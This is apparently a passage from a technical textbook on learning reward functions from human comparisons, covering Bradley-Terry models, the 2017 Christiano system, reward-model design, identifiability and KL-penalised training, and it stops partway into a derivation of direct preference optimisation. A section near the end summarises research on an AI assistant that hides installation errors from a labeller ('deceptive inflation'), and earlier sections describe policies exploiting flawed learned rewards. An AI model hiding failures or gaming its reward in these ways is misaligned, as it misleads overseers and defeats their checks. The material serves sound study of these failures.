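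Suppose the labellers do compare A and C, and A wins only 60% of the time. That frequency corresponds to a gap of about 0.4, but the other two pairs imply a gap of 2. Dong and colleagues test for this kind of mismatch by converting each frequency to a gap and adding the gaps around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. For any reward function the sum must be zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. Here the sum is $1 + 1 - 0.4 = 1.6$.

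With few comparisons, this could be chance. Even if the true rate were 88%, A would win three or fewer out of five about one time in nine. With several hundred comparisons per pair, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and no reward function fits all three results. Replacing the Gumbel errors with another distribution would not help. In any model where a wider reward gap means a higher chance of winning, A must beat C more often than it beats B, which is not the case here.

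So the labellers were not all choosing by one hidden reward with the same amount of error. Perhaps A and C are hard to compare because A is short and witty and C is long and thorough, while B has something in common with each. Or the labellers may want different things from a summary. We can't tell which from the three percentages. The percentages still put the summaries in a consistent order, with A first and C last, so a developer who only wants the best summary may not care.

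The fitting procedure gives no warning in this case. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, it returns two gaps of about 0.46, which predict 61% for A against B, 61% for B against C and 72% for A against C. The fitted model therefore predicts that A against C is the most lopsided of the three contests, when it was actually the closest.

### Comparisons instead of scores

Labellers' scores are hard to keep consistent, although they would seem to give more information than comparisons. A 7 and a 4 convey a distance as well as an order, and no choice model would be needed to get numbers, but a 7 may not mean the same thing to two people, or to one person on different days. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for robot movements. They report this as their experience and give no measurements.

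In a related experiment, the researchers replaced the human labeller with a program that knew the true reward. The program either picked the better of two clips or gave each clip's exact total reward, and the researchers trained a network on one kind of answer or the other. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though the exact totals are enough to work out the comparisons. The researchers think this is probably because the totals varied widely in scale, which made them hard for a network to predict. In the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards so that effectively only the sign was left, the two methods gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better. The experiment is evidence about training networks, but it does not test whether people compare clips more consistently than they score them, because no people were involved.

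Comparisons have since become the norm for language models. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep any ratings as supplementary information. A comparison only shows that one response is better than the other, and the model can learn from the pair even if both are wrong.

### The 2017 system

Christiano and colleagues' system runs three processes at once. The policy acts in a simulator and trains on predicted rewards, a person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, and a reward predictor trains on the answers collected so far. Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards "can't tell" answers.

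A clip contains many steps, so the predictor $\hat r$ gives a number to each step and the choice model compares the totals:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with total predicted rewards in place of $r(A)$ and $r(B)$. Nobody labels individual steps, so the predictor has to learn from many overlapping examples which steps made one clip better. Comparing single frames would avoid that problem, but the researchers would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. The researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which labellers spent their effort watching the clip rather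 than getting oriented.

One of three changes to the basic method was to assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The probability of choosing the first clip then becomes $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the first clip's predicted reward minus the second's. The plain model doesn't account for people sometimes pressing the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Suppose the predictor puts one clip ahead by 6 points and the labeller picks the other. Under the plain model, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has a magnitude of almost 1, its maximum. With the 10% allowance, the magnitude is about 0.04, so a label that is probably a mistake has little effect on the predictor.

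They also trained several predictors, usually three, each on a different random resample of the answers, and averaged their normalised outputs. To choose the next queries, the system drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the person those on which the predictors disagreed most. The researchers call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

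Some theoretical work addresses which comparisons are worth requesting. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the statistical information in a single comparison when the reward is linear in some features. The information grows with the difference between the two items' features and with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first item wins. For the same difference in features, a pair at 50% carries about 25 times as much information as a pair at 99%. The formula assumes that the choice model is right, but a real pair may be at 50% because both items are baffling, in which case the answer provides very little information.

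Labelling continued throughout training, at a falling rate. The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so the predictor needs labels for the new behaviour as well as the old.

### What the system learned

The researchers first tested the system on eight simulated robot tasks with hidden reward functions and no torque penalty. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained directly on the true reward, although training was less stable. They also trained agents on comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as the program's.

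Seven Atari games were harder. The researchers blanked out the score on the screen and collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. Each comparison used two clips of 25 steps, for a total of 275,000 steps, or about half of 1% of the 50 million that an agent played. The agents improved substantially on most of the games. Agents trained on the program's answers matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and BeamRider, but never caught up with it in Breakout and Space Invaders. Agents trained on human answers typically did as well as those trained on the program's answers, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

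Human feedback worked better than the built-in reward on two tasks, Ant and Enduro. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to run. Labellers were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and their answers trained it significantly better than the program's answers did. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent has to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes any, so it learns little from the game's score. Labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers beat one trained on the score with a comparable algorithm.

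The Enduro result does not fit the theory behind the method well. If neither clip shows a car being passed, both have the same true reward and a labeller should be indifferent. Under the choice model, preferring the clip in which the car is catching up is an error. But people consistently preferred that clip, and this helped because they were supplying the kind of reward shaping that designers otherwise have to write by hand.

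The labellers in these tests seem to have been applying set criteria more than expressing their own preferences. They were contractors who received detailed instructions. For the one-legged Hopper robot, for example, they were told to judge movement to the right first and use height as a tiebreaker. For the Atari games, they had to play for five minutes before labelling. The human results come from a single run per task, whereas the other curves average three to five runs.

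No true reward existed for the new behaviours. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the game Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

### The Pong agent that would not score

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, using the program's answers in place of human ones. In one version, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. Its rallies were extremely long and repeated the same sequence over and over.

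Every answer followed the true reward, so no labeller had made a mistake. But the clips all came from an agent that could barely play. Such an agent presumably concedes many points and scores few, so the comparisons would have given the predictor plenty of information about missing the ball and little about getting it past the opponent. The researchers give a similar explanation: as the agent's behaviour changed, the predictor turned out to have captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part produced strange behaviour. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with policy training.

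### From clips to written responses

For a language model, the two clips become two responses to the same prompt. The reward predictor is itself a language model with a small modification. A pretrained model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state, and an output layer uses that list to predict the next token. Developers remove this layer and put in one that produces a single number:

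$$r_\eta(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the combined prompt and response. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA it is a list of 4,096 numbers, and $\eta$ is a list of weights of the same length. Liu and colleagues point out that with $\phi$ held fixed, fitting $\eta$ is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In practice, developers usually train the whole network on the cross-entropy loss. Lambert notes that they most often go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

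For the question about the South African president from the PRISM dataset, if the reward model scores "Jacob Zuma" at 0.2 and the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa at 1.7, it gives the recorded preference for the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 82%. One training step then widens the gap between the scores slightly. During reinforcement learning, the same network scores each response on its own.

The pretrained model matters because the comparison data are sparse. In the example with three summaries, labellers compared each pair many times, and the percentages determined the gaps. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts chess, where a limited number of players play many games, with RLHF, where there are about as many responses as comparisons. A typical response appears only once or twice, so there is no percentage to fit. The network can only estimate a gap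 by treating similar responses alike, and which responses it treats as similar depends mostly on pretraining. The paper also compares using one scale for prompts from very different domains to rating chess, Go and poker players together.

Making finer distinctions can make a representation better or worse. Two responses with the same $\phi$ must get the same score, so a coarse representation loses real differences. But Dong and colleagues prove that when merging several people's comparisons, a finer representation can expose more loops like the one between A, B and C, which no single score can fit. In their experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

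Labellers can also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI's researchers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent. So the researchers kept all the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses.

The lesson from Pong applies more loosely to language models. Lambert writes that developers try to collect comparisons of responses from the current model or a closely related one, because models write differently. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 14 stages. He adds that the need for such data is not well documented. The data is also expensive, and a typical contract with a data company delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. Teams that cannot afford this often have another language model make the comparisons.

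### Reward models that reason before they judge

A reward model that outputs a single number scores a response in one pass and gives no reasons. Because the underlying network can generate text, researchers increasingly have it write an assessment first. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, call the older kind discriminative and the newer kind generative. A generative reward model takes instructions, a prompt and two responses, and produces a verdict such as "A". Reasoning versions first write an analysis of both responses.

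One way to train such a model is to reward it for agreeing with people. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) does this for stories in two stages. The model first learns to imitate a stronger model's written assessments, excluding those with inconsistent verdicts or a bias towards the response in a particular position. It then trains by reinforcement learning on the excluded pairs, which still have human labels, with a reward that depends on whether its verdict matches the label. The labels cover only the verdict, so the model is rewarded equally for choosing the right story whether its argument is good or bad.

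Written reasoning takes time and is unnecessary for some pairs. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) has the model answer five times in parallel and uses the level of agreement among the answers to decide whether to reason at length.

It is unclear how much better these models are. Lambert's textbook reports that they tend to score lower than conventional reward models on benchmarks. But in *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one model of each kind from the same 3-billion-parameter language model on the same comparisons, and the generative one was significantly better at picking the preferred response. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used each model to train a policy.

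Wang and colleagues attribute this to the conversion of verdicts into scores. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, usually the probability that the reward model assigns to the verdict "A" when A is the new response and B is a reference response. After the model has generated its reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so a slightly better response and a much better one get nearly the same score. Wang and colleagues instead sample a group of responses, have the model compare them with one another, and use each response's number of wins as its reward. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for chat responses, this raised the policy's result from 35.8% to 41.3%.

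This kind of reward depends on which other responses are in the group, so the same answer can score 5 in a weak group and 1 in a strong one. The verdicts can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues resolve these cycles by repeating the comparisons and finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. A conventional reward model cannot produce a cycle because it gives each response a numerical score, and numbers always have an order.

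### Recording the strength of a preference

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order. If summaries A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a policy that writes A half the time and C the other half does as well as one that always writes B. If the gap between A and B were larger, the first policy would do better. But a recorded comparison shows only which summary a person preferred, not by how much.

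Many labellers do give more than that. Lambert describes scales with five or eight points, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers then usually reduce to a winner and a loser. Meta tried to keep the extra information for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

For example, if a labeller rates the responses 5 and 2, the margin could be 3, and the reward model has to score the chosen response more than 3 points higher before the loss falls below 0.69. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) uses margins again, for role-playing dialogue, and adapts them during training.

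A margin depends on the exact number the labeller gives. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses only the order of such signals, and only among comparisons where that order is likely to be meaningful. Response time can serve as a signal, since people often decide faster when their preference is strong. But some people are faster overall, so the method ranks each labeller's comparisons separately. It then trains the reward model to assign larger reward differences to higher-ranked comparisons.

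Suppose a labeller decides one comparison quickly and another slowly, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the reward gaps that the model predicts in favour of her two choices. ResponseRank gives the observed ranking the probability

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last, so training pushes the real gaps above zero. The probability is 49% if the model predicts gaps of 2 and 1, but 22% if it predicts 1 and 2, so training favours the wider gap for the quick decision. The Bradley-Terry model would give both predictions the same probability. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to $e^{s}/(e^{s}+1)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can mix in data that have no strength signal.

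On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry's performance using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues found that real response times were not a useful signal in MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. The labellers also had to fill in justifications and other ratings, which may have obscured any hesitation over the choice itself. Using the labellers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear improved the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

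Agreement between annotators was the best signal. Four people had labelled each MultiPref comparison, and ranking the comparisons by how much the four agreed raised the score by 3 points. It also matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Anyone starting from scratch would save less, because measuring agreement requires several labels for every pair, and most datasets have only one.

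## What comparisons cannot reveal about the reward

Even if a true reward exists, labellers choose by it exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and developers can collect unlimited comparisons, many reward functions would fit the data equally well. Statisticians call such a reward partially identifiable, because unlimited data narrows it to a set of candidates but not to a single one. The ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates have the same best policy and the developer only wants that policy.

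### A constant for every prompt

Adding the same number to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. For a language model, the number can differ between prompts, because labellers compare only responses to the same prompt.

The best policy doesn't change either. If we add $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$, the expected reward of a policy becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r(x,y)+c(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[c(x)\big]$$

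and the last term is the same for every policy, because a policy chooses responses and not prompts. In practice, training usually includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the constant still makes no difference. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The constant multiplies all the factors for a prompt by the same amount, and the rescaling cancels it.

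Each prompt's constant matters if someone compares scores across prompts, for example by pooling the responses to a thousand prompts and keeping the hundred with the highest scores. According to *Poolwise* (2026), training on comparisons leaves these constants undetermined, whereas training a model to predict numerical ratings ties them to the raters' scale. The constants cancel if training subtracts the average reward for each prompt, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes.

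Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. Its best policy is to get there quickly. If we add 2 to the reward at every step, each step earns a point, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever. Two clips of the same length gain the same total from the change, so comparing them can't show which reward is right. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their own experiments. They suggest that it may partly explain why researchers often make every episode last the same number of steps, since the constant then doesn't affect which policy is best.

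### The unit of reward

The Bradley-Terry model can include a number $\beta$ for how consistently labellers choose:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big)$$

The data only determine the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap, so developers usually fix the unit by setting $\beta$ to 1. The choice of unit doesn't change the best policy, but it affects how much weight the reward has relative to anything measured separately, such as the KL penalty.

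Comparisons reveal less about the reward if labellers never make mistakes. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 points and a gamble with even odds of a win or a 10-point loss. The gamble is worse than the safe action if a win is worth 9 points, since it averages −0.5, but better if a win is worth 11, since it then averages 0.5. In both cases, a labeller who never errs prefers a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss, so her answers can't show whether to gamble, however many she gives.

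Now suppose that labellers make errors and $\beta = 0.1$. They prefer the safe result to a loss 73% of the time. They prefer a win to the safe result 71% of the time if the win is worth 9 points, and 75% if it is worth 11. These frequencies show whether the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) warn in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. If labellers make more mistakes about wins than about losses, perhaps because wins are harder to see on video, the learner will misjudge the gap. A model could give each response its own noise level, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot then determine both the rewards and the noise levels. The paper proposes also collecting judgements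 of whether each response meets a lower and a higher standard of quality. For example, if the standards are set at 0 and 1 and the noise is normally distributed, a response that meets the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Different steps, same total

A robot has to pick up a parcel and deliver it. One reward function gives 10 points for the delivery. Another gives 4 points for picking up the parcel and 6 for delivering it, and takes the 4 points back if the robot puts the parcel down elsewhere or is still holding it when time runs out. Every complete run has the same return under both, either 10 or 0, so comparing complete runs can't reveal which reward the labellers have in mind.

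The second reward is the first plus potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell proved leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The potential $\Phi$ is 4 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise. Comparing short clips can distinguish the two rewards. If one clip shows the robot picking up the parcel and another shows it waiting, the first reward predicts a tie and the second predicts a preference for the pickup.

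Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how far each kind of data determines the reward, assuming unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry errors. Comparisons of complete runs determine it up to potential shaping, with the same potential at every starting state, and up to arbitrary changes to the rewards for steps the agent can never reach. Comparisons of clips of every length, starting anywhere, determine the reward for every possible step. The lengths must vary because adding a constant to the reward for every step does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length.

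None of these ambiguities affects the best policy as long as the environment stays the same. Shaping remains harmless even if the effects of actions change, provided the discount factor stays the same. But unreachable steps become a problem if the change makes them reachable. If a door was locked throughout training, an agent deployed in a building where the door is open will act on an arbitrary learned reward for whatever lies behind it.

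Demonstrations can also fail to reveal how much an expert values each outcome of a gamble, because her choice depends on the gamble's average value. At even odds, her behaviour fits a reward of 9 points for a win and −10 for a loss as well as it fits −0.5 for either outcome. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 7.1 points on average under the first reward but still −0.5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the odds change, a reward learned from this kind of data could give an action any average value. Comparisons avoid this problem if labellers judge the outcome, because they can see that a win is better than a loss.

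Since some differences between rewards don't matter, developers can save labellers' time by not asking about them. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) choose the questions that should reveal most about a property the developer cares about, such as how behaviours rank in the environment where the system will be used. Their method did up to 85% better at learning rewards that transfer to new settings than the usual method, which tries to identify every parameter of the reward.

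### Behaviour that nobody compared

The theorems assume that labellers compare every possible run, but real datasets cover only some kinds of behaviour. For other kinds, a reward model has to extrapolate from features that correlated with good behaviour in the data.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks with a known reward. They generated runs of varying quality by adding different amounts of random action to a policy trained on that reward. They then labelled 52,326 pairs of runs according to the known reward, fitted a reward model to the labelled pairs, and trained a new policy on the model's scores. The table compares this policy with one trained directly on the known reward.

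| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on known reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The new policies failed even though they scored higher on the learned reward than the successful policies did, so poor training was not the cause. In the feeding task, for instance, the new policy's learned return averaged 277, against 124 for the policy trained on the known reward, but its true return averaged −27, against 129.

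The feeding robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative if the spoon is behind it. A sensible reward contains $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. Almost all the runs approached from the front, where $-|d|$ and $-d$ are equal, and the reward model learned something closer to $-d$. Moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head therefore earned more reward than feeding the patient. More runs from the front would not have corrected the mistake.

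In the reaching task, high rewards in the data happened to coincide with slightly faster joint movements. The policy trained on the learned reward folded the robot's arm and spun it at speeds absent from the reward model's training data. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved the result, but it didn't solve the problem in the feeding task, because the spoon's position matters there.

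Accuracy on new pairs did not reveal these failures, because the test pairs came from the same kinds of runs as the training pairs. In experiments with simulated labelling errors, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model could observe the food. A policy trained on the known reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) derives an error bound for a learner that tries to infer what it cannot observe. One part of the bound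 shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but another depends on how accurately the learner has modelled the hidden state, and more comparisons do not reduce it.

### More reward or better decisions?

So far, labellers have chosen as the model assumes. The standard model for clips is the partial-return model, in which people tend to prefer the clip that contains more reward. Knox and colleagues propose instead that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions were closer to the best available. If actions have predictable effects and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

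$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return obtainable from state $s$. The formula compares the best return available at the start of the clip with the best still available after it, including what the agent earned in between.

For example, a delivery van is five steps from its destination on a straight road. It loses 1 point for each step and an extra point for crossing a rough patch just ahead, so the best possible return is −6. In one clip, the van drives two steps forward over the rough patch. It loses 3 points and needs three more steps, so its regret is $-6-(-3-3)=0$. In the other clip, the van drives two steps in the wrong direction. It loses only 2 points but is now seven steps and a rough patch away, so its regret is $-6-(-2-8)=4$.

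The partial-return model predicts that only 27% of people will prefer the first clip, because it contains less reward. The regret model predicts 98%. It also explains why Christiano and colleagues' labellers favoured a car that was only catching up with another in Enduro, since a good driver catches up with other cars.

The wrong choice model can produce a wrong reward even from unlimited data. Suppose labellers judge decisions, but the fitting procedure assumes that they add up rewards. They consider taking the gamble with a 9-point win a slight mistake, so they prefer the safe clip by the same small margin whether the gamble was won or lost. The procedure therefore assigns −0.5 to both a win and a loss. A policy trained on this reward plays safe, which is right at even odds, but it also refuses the gamble when the chance of winning is 90%. These comparisons have the same weakness as demonstrations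 because the labellers are not judging outcomes.

To test which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, with adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers learned these rules, played several rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

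The regret model predicted people's preferences better than the partial return model, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. These losses correspond to giving people's answers a probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position, as the regret model predicts.

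When training data were limited, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than rewards fitted with the partial-return model. With more data, both models produced near-optimal policies, though those from the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clips specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those clips, its policies did worse than a random policy.

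They also prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret always determines the best policies, even if labellers never make errors and clips have equal length. This requires labellers who can recognise the best behaviour. The regret model still did better in the delivery game, where they deliberately made the best behaviour hard to recognise, but the requirement is demanding for tasks in which labellers are not experts.

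For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two models make the same predictions, because both responses start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. The predictions can differ when a labeller judges one turn of a longer conversation, since a clarifying question may be useless in itself but lead to a much better answer.

### What labellers expect of the agent

Even a labeller who recognises the best behaviour may not expect the agent to manage it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, by Sylee Dandekar and colleagues, illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but the inland road is better for a car that sometimes swerves. If a labeller prefers the cliff road because she overestimates the car, it may learn to take that road and drive off the cliff. Dandekar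 and colleagues therefore replace the best possible policy in the regret model with the policy the labeller believes the agent will follow.

They tested the idea on a grid with cliffs, using an agent that sometimes moved at random and simulated labellers with different beliefs about how often it did so. When half the agent's moves were random, the average return was −7.4 with labellers who believed this and −8.5 with labellers who assumed a perfect agent. When none were random, the average return was 7.9 with labellers who believed this and 3.5 with labellers who believed half were. Correct beliefs gave the best return at three of the four levels of randomness, but with 10% random moves the return was higher when labellers assumed a perfect agent (3.1 against 1.5).

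The researchers then tried to change people's beliefs. Before comparing 15 pairs of simulated driving videos, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each pair contained a faster clip and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The analysis used 46 people per group and included only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

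People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we pick one person from each group at random, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. Presumably, the videos did not change how much people value safety or speed, but a standard reward model would treat the difference in answers as a difference in reward.

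Comparing labellers with one another can reveal some of these effects, but not a tendency they all share. If everyone leans towards longer answers, votes alone can't show whether length is part of what people want or a bias in how they judge. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that an average bias of this kind can be moved into the reward without changing the probability of any vote. Differences between labellers' biases can still be recovered if the pool of labellers is suitably connected. To address labellers' beliefs about an agent, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing them a representative sample of its current behaviour before they start.

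### Labellers who see only part of what happened

A labeller may also be wrong about what the agent has done. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI assistant that installs software while a labeller sees only a log. The assistant can suppress a command's error messages, so if the log is blank, the labeller can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

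Lang and colleagues assume that she judges a log by the average return of everything that might have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. Standard RLHF treats her answers as judgements of what really happened. With unlimited comparisons, and if each course of events always produces the same log, it learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B\big(\tau' \mid O(\tau)\big)\,G(\tau')$$

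up to a constant. Here $O(\tau)$ is what she sees of trajectory $\tau$, $B$ is her belief about what happened, and $G$ is the true return.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and a skipped one 0. If the evaluator sees an error message, she values the outcome at −5. If she sees a blank log and thinks there is a 90% chance of a skipped installation and a 10% chance of a hidden failure, she values it at −0.5. Hiding the message therefore raises the learned return of the same failure by 4.5 points.

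Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better than the best policy because it makes the labeller overestimate it more. The opposite problem, overjustification, comes from a labeller who is too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves the log blank, and she assumes that a blank log means the assistant did nothing. The assistant then gets a higher learned return by printing a long, detailed log, even though she would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy is best under $G_{\text{obs}}$ but not under the true return, and the best true policy is not also best under $G_{\text{obs}}$, then the first policy must show at least one of these faults.

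A developer who knew exactly what the labeller believed could correct for those beliefs, but some ambiguity may remain. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the labeller considers the two cases equally likely, the developer can learn only the average of their values from her choices. Values of 6 for each fit her answers, and so do 16 with suppression and −4 without it. Under the second pair, hiding errors is the best policy. In the example with the detailed log, by contrast, her choices and beliefs together determine the return up to a constant.

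Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small simulations where standard RLHF had led to a suboptimal policy. It found the best policy in three, but they attributed one of these successes to luck because their theory predicted that the return would remain ambiguous. In the fourth, the assistant continued to hide errors. The simulations gave the learner the labeller's exact beliefs, which nobody knows for a real person. One alternative they mention is to combine cheap judgements of the log with fewer expensive ones in which the labeller checks everything that happened.

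## Training on the estimate and testing it without the truth

A reward model is most reliable on responses like the ones people compared. A policy trained only to raise its score would soon leave those responses behind, so developers usually charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, the language model as it stood before this stage of training. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

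where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows when the new policy often writes what the old one rarely wrote. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the penalty increases per nat. (In the previous section, $\beta$ stood for how consistently labellers choose.) Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also preserves some variety, because without it the policy could settle on a single high-scoring answer.

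### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. If we solve this equation for $\hat r$ and put the result into the objective, the value of any policy $\pi$ on prompt $x$ becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

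The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. This policy multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Reinforcement learning approaches this policy step by step, though a real run may stop well short of it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Solving for the reward gives

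$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

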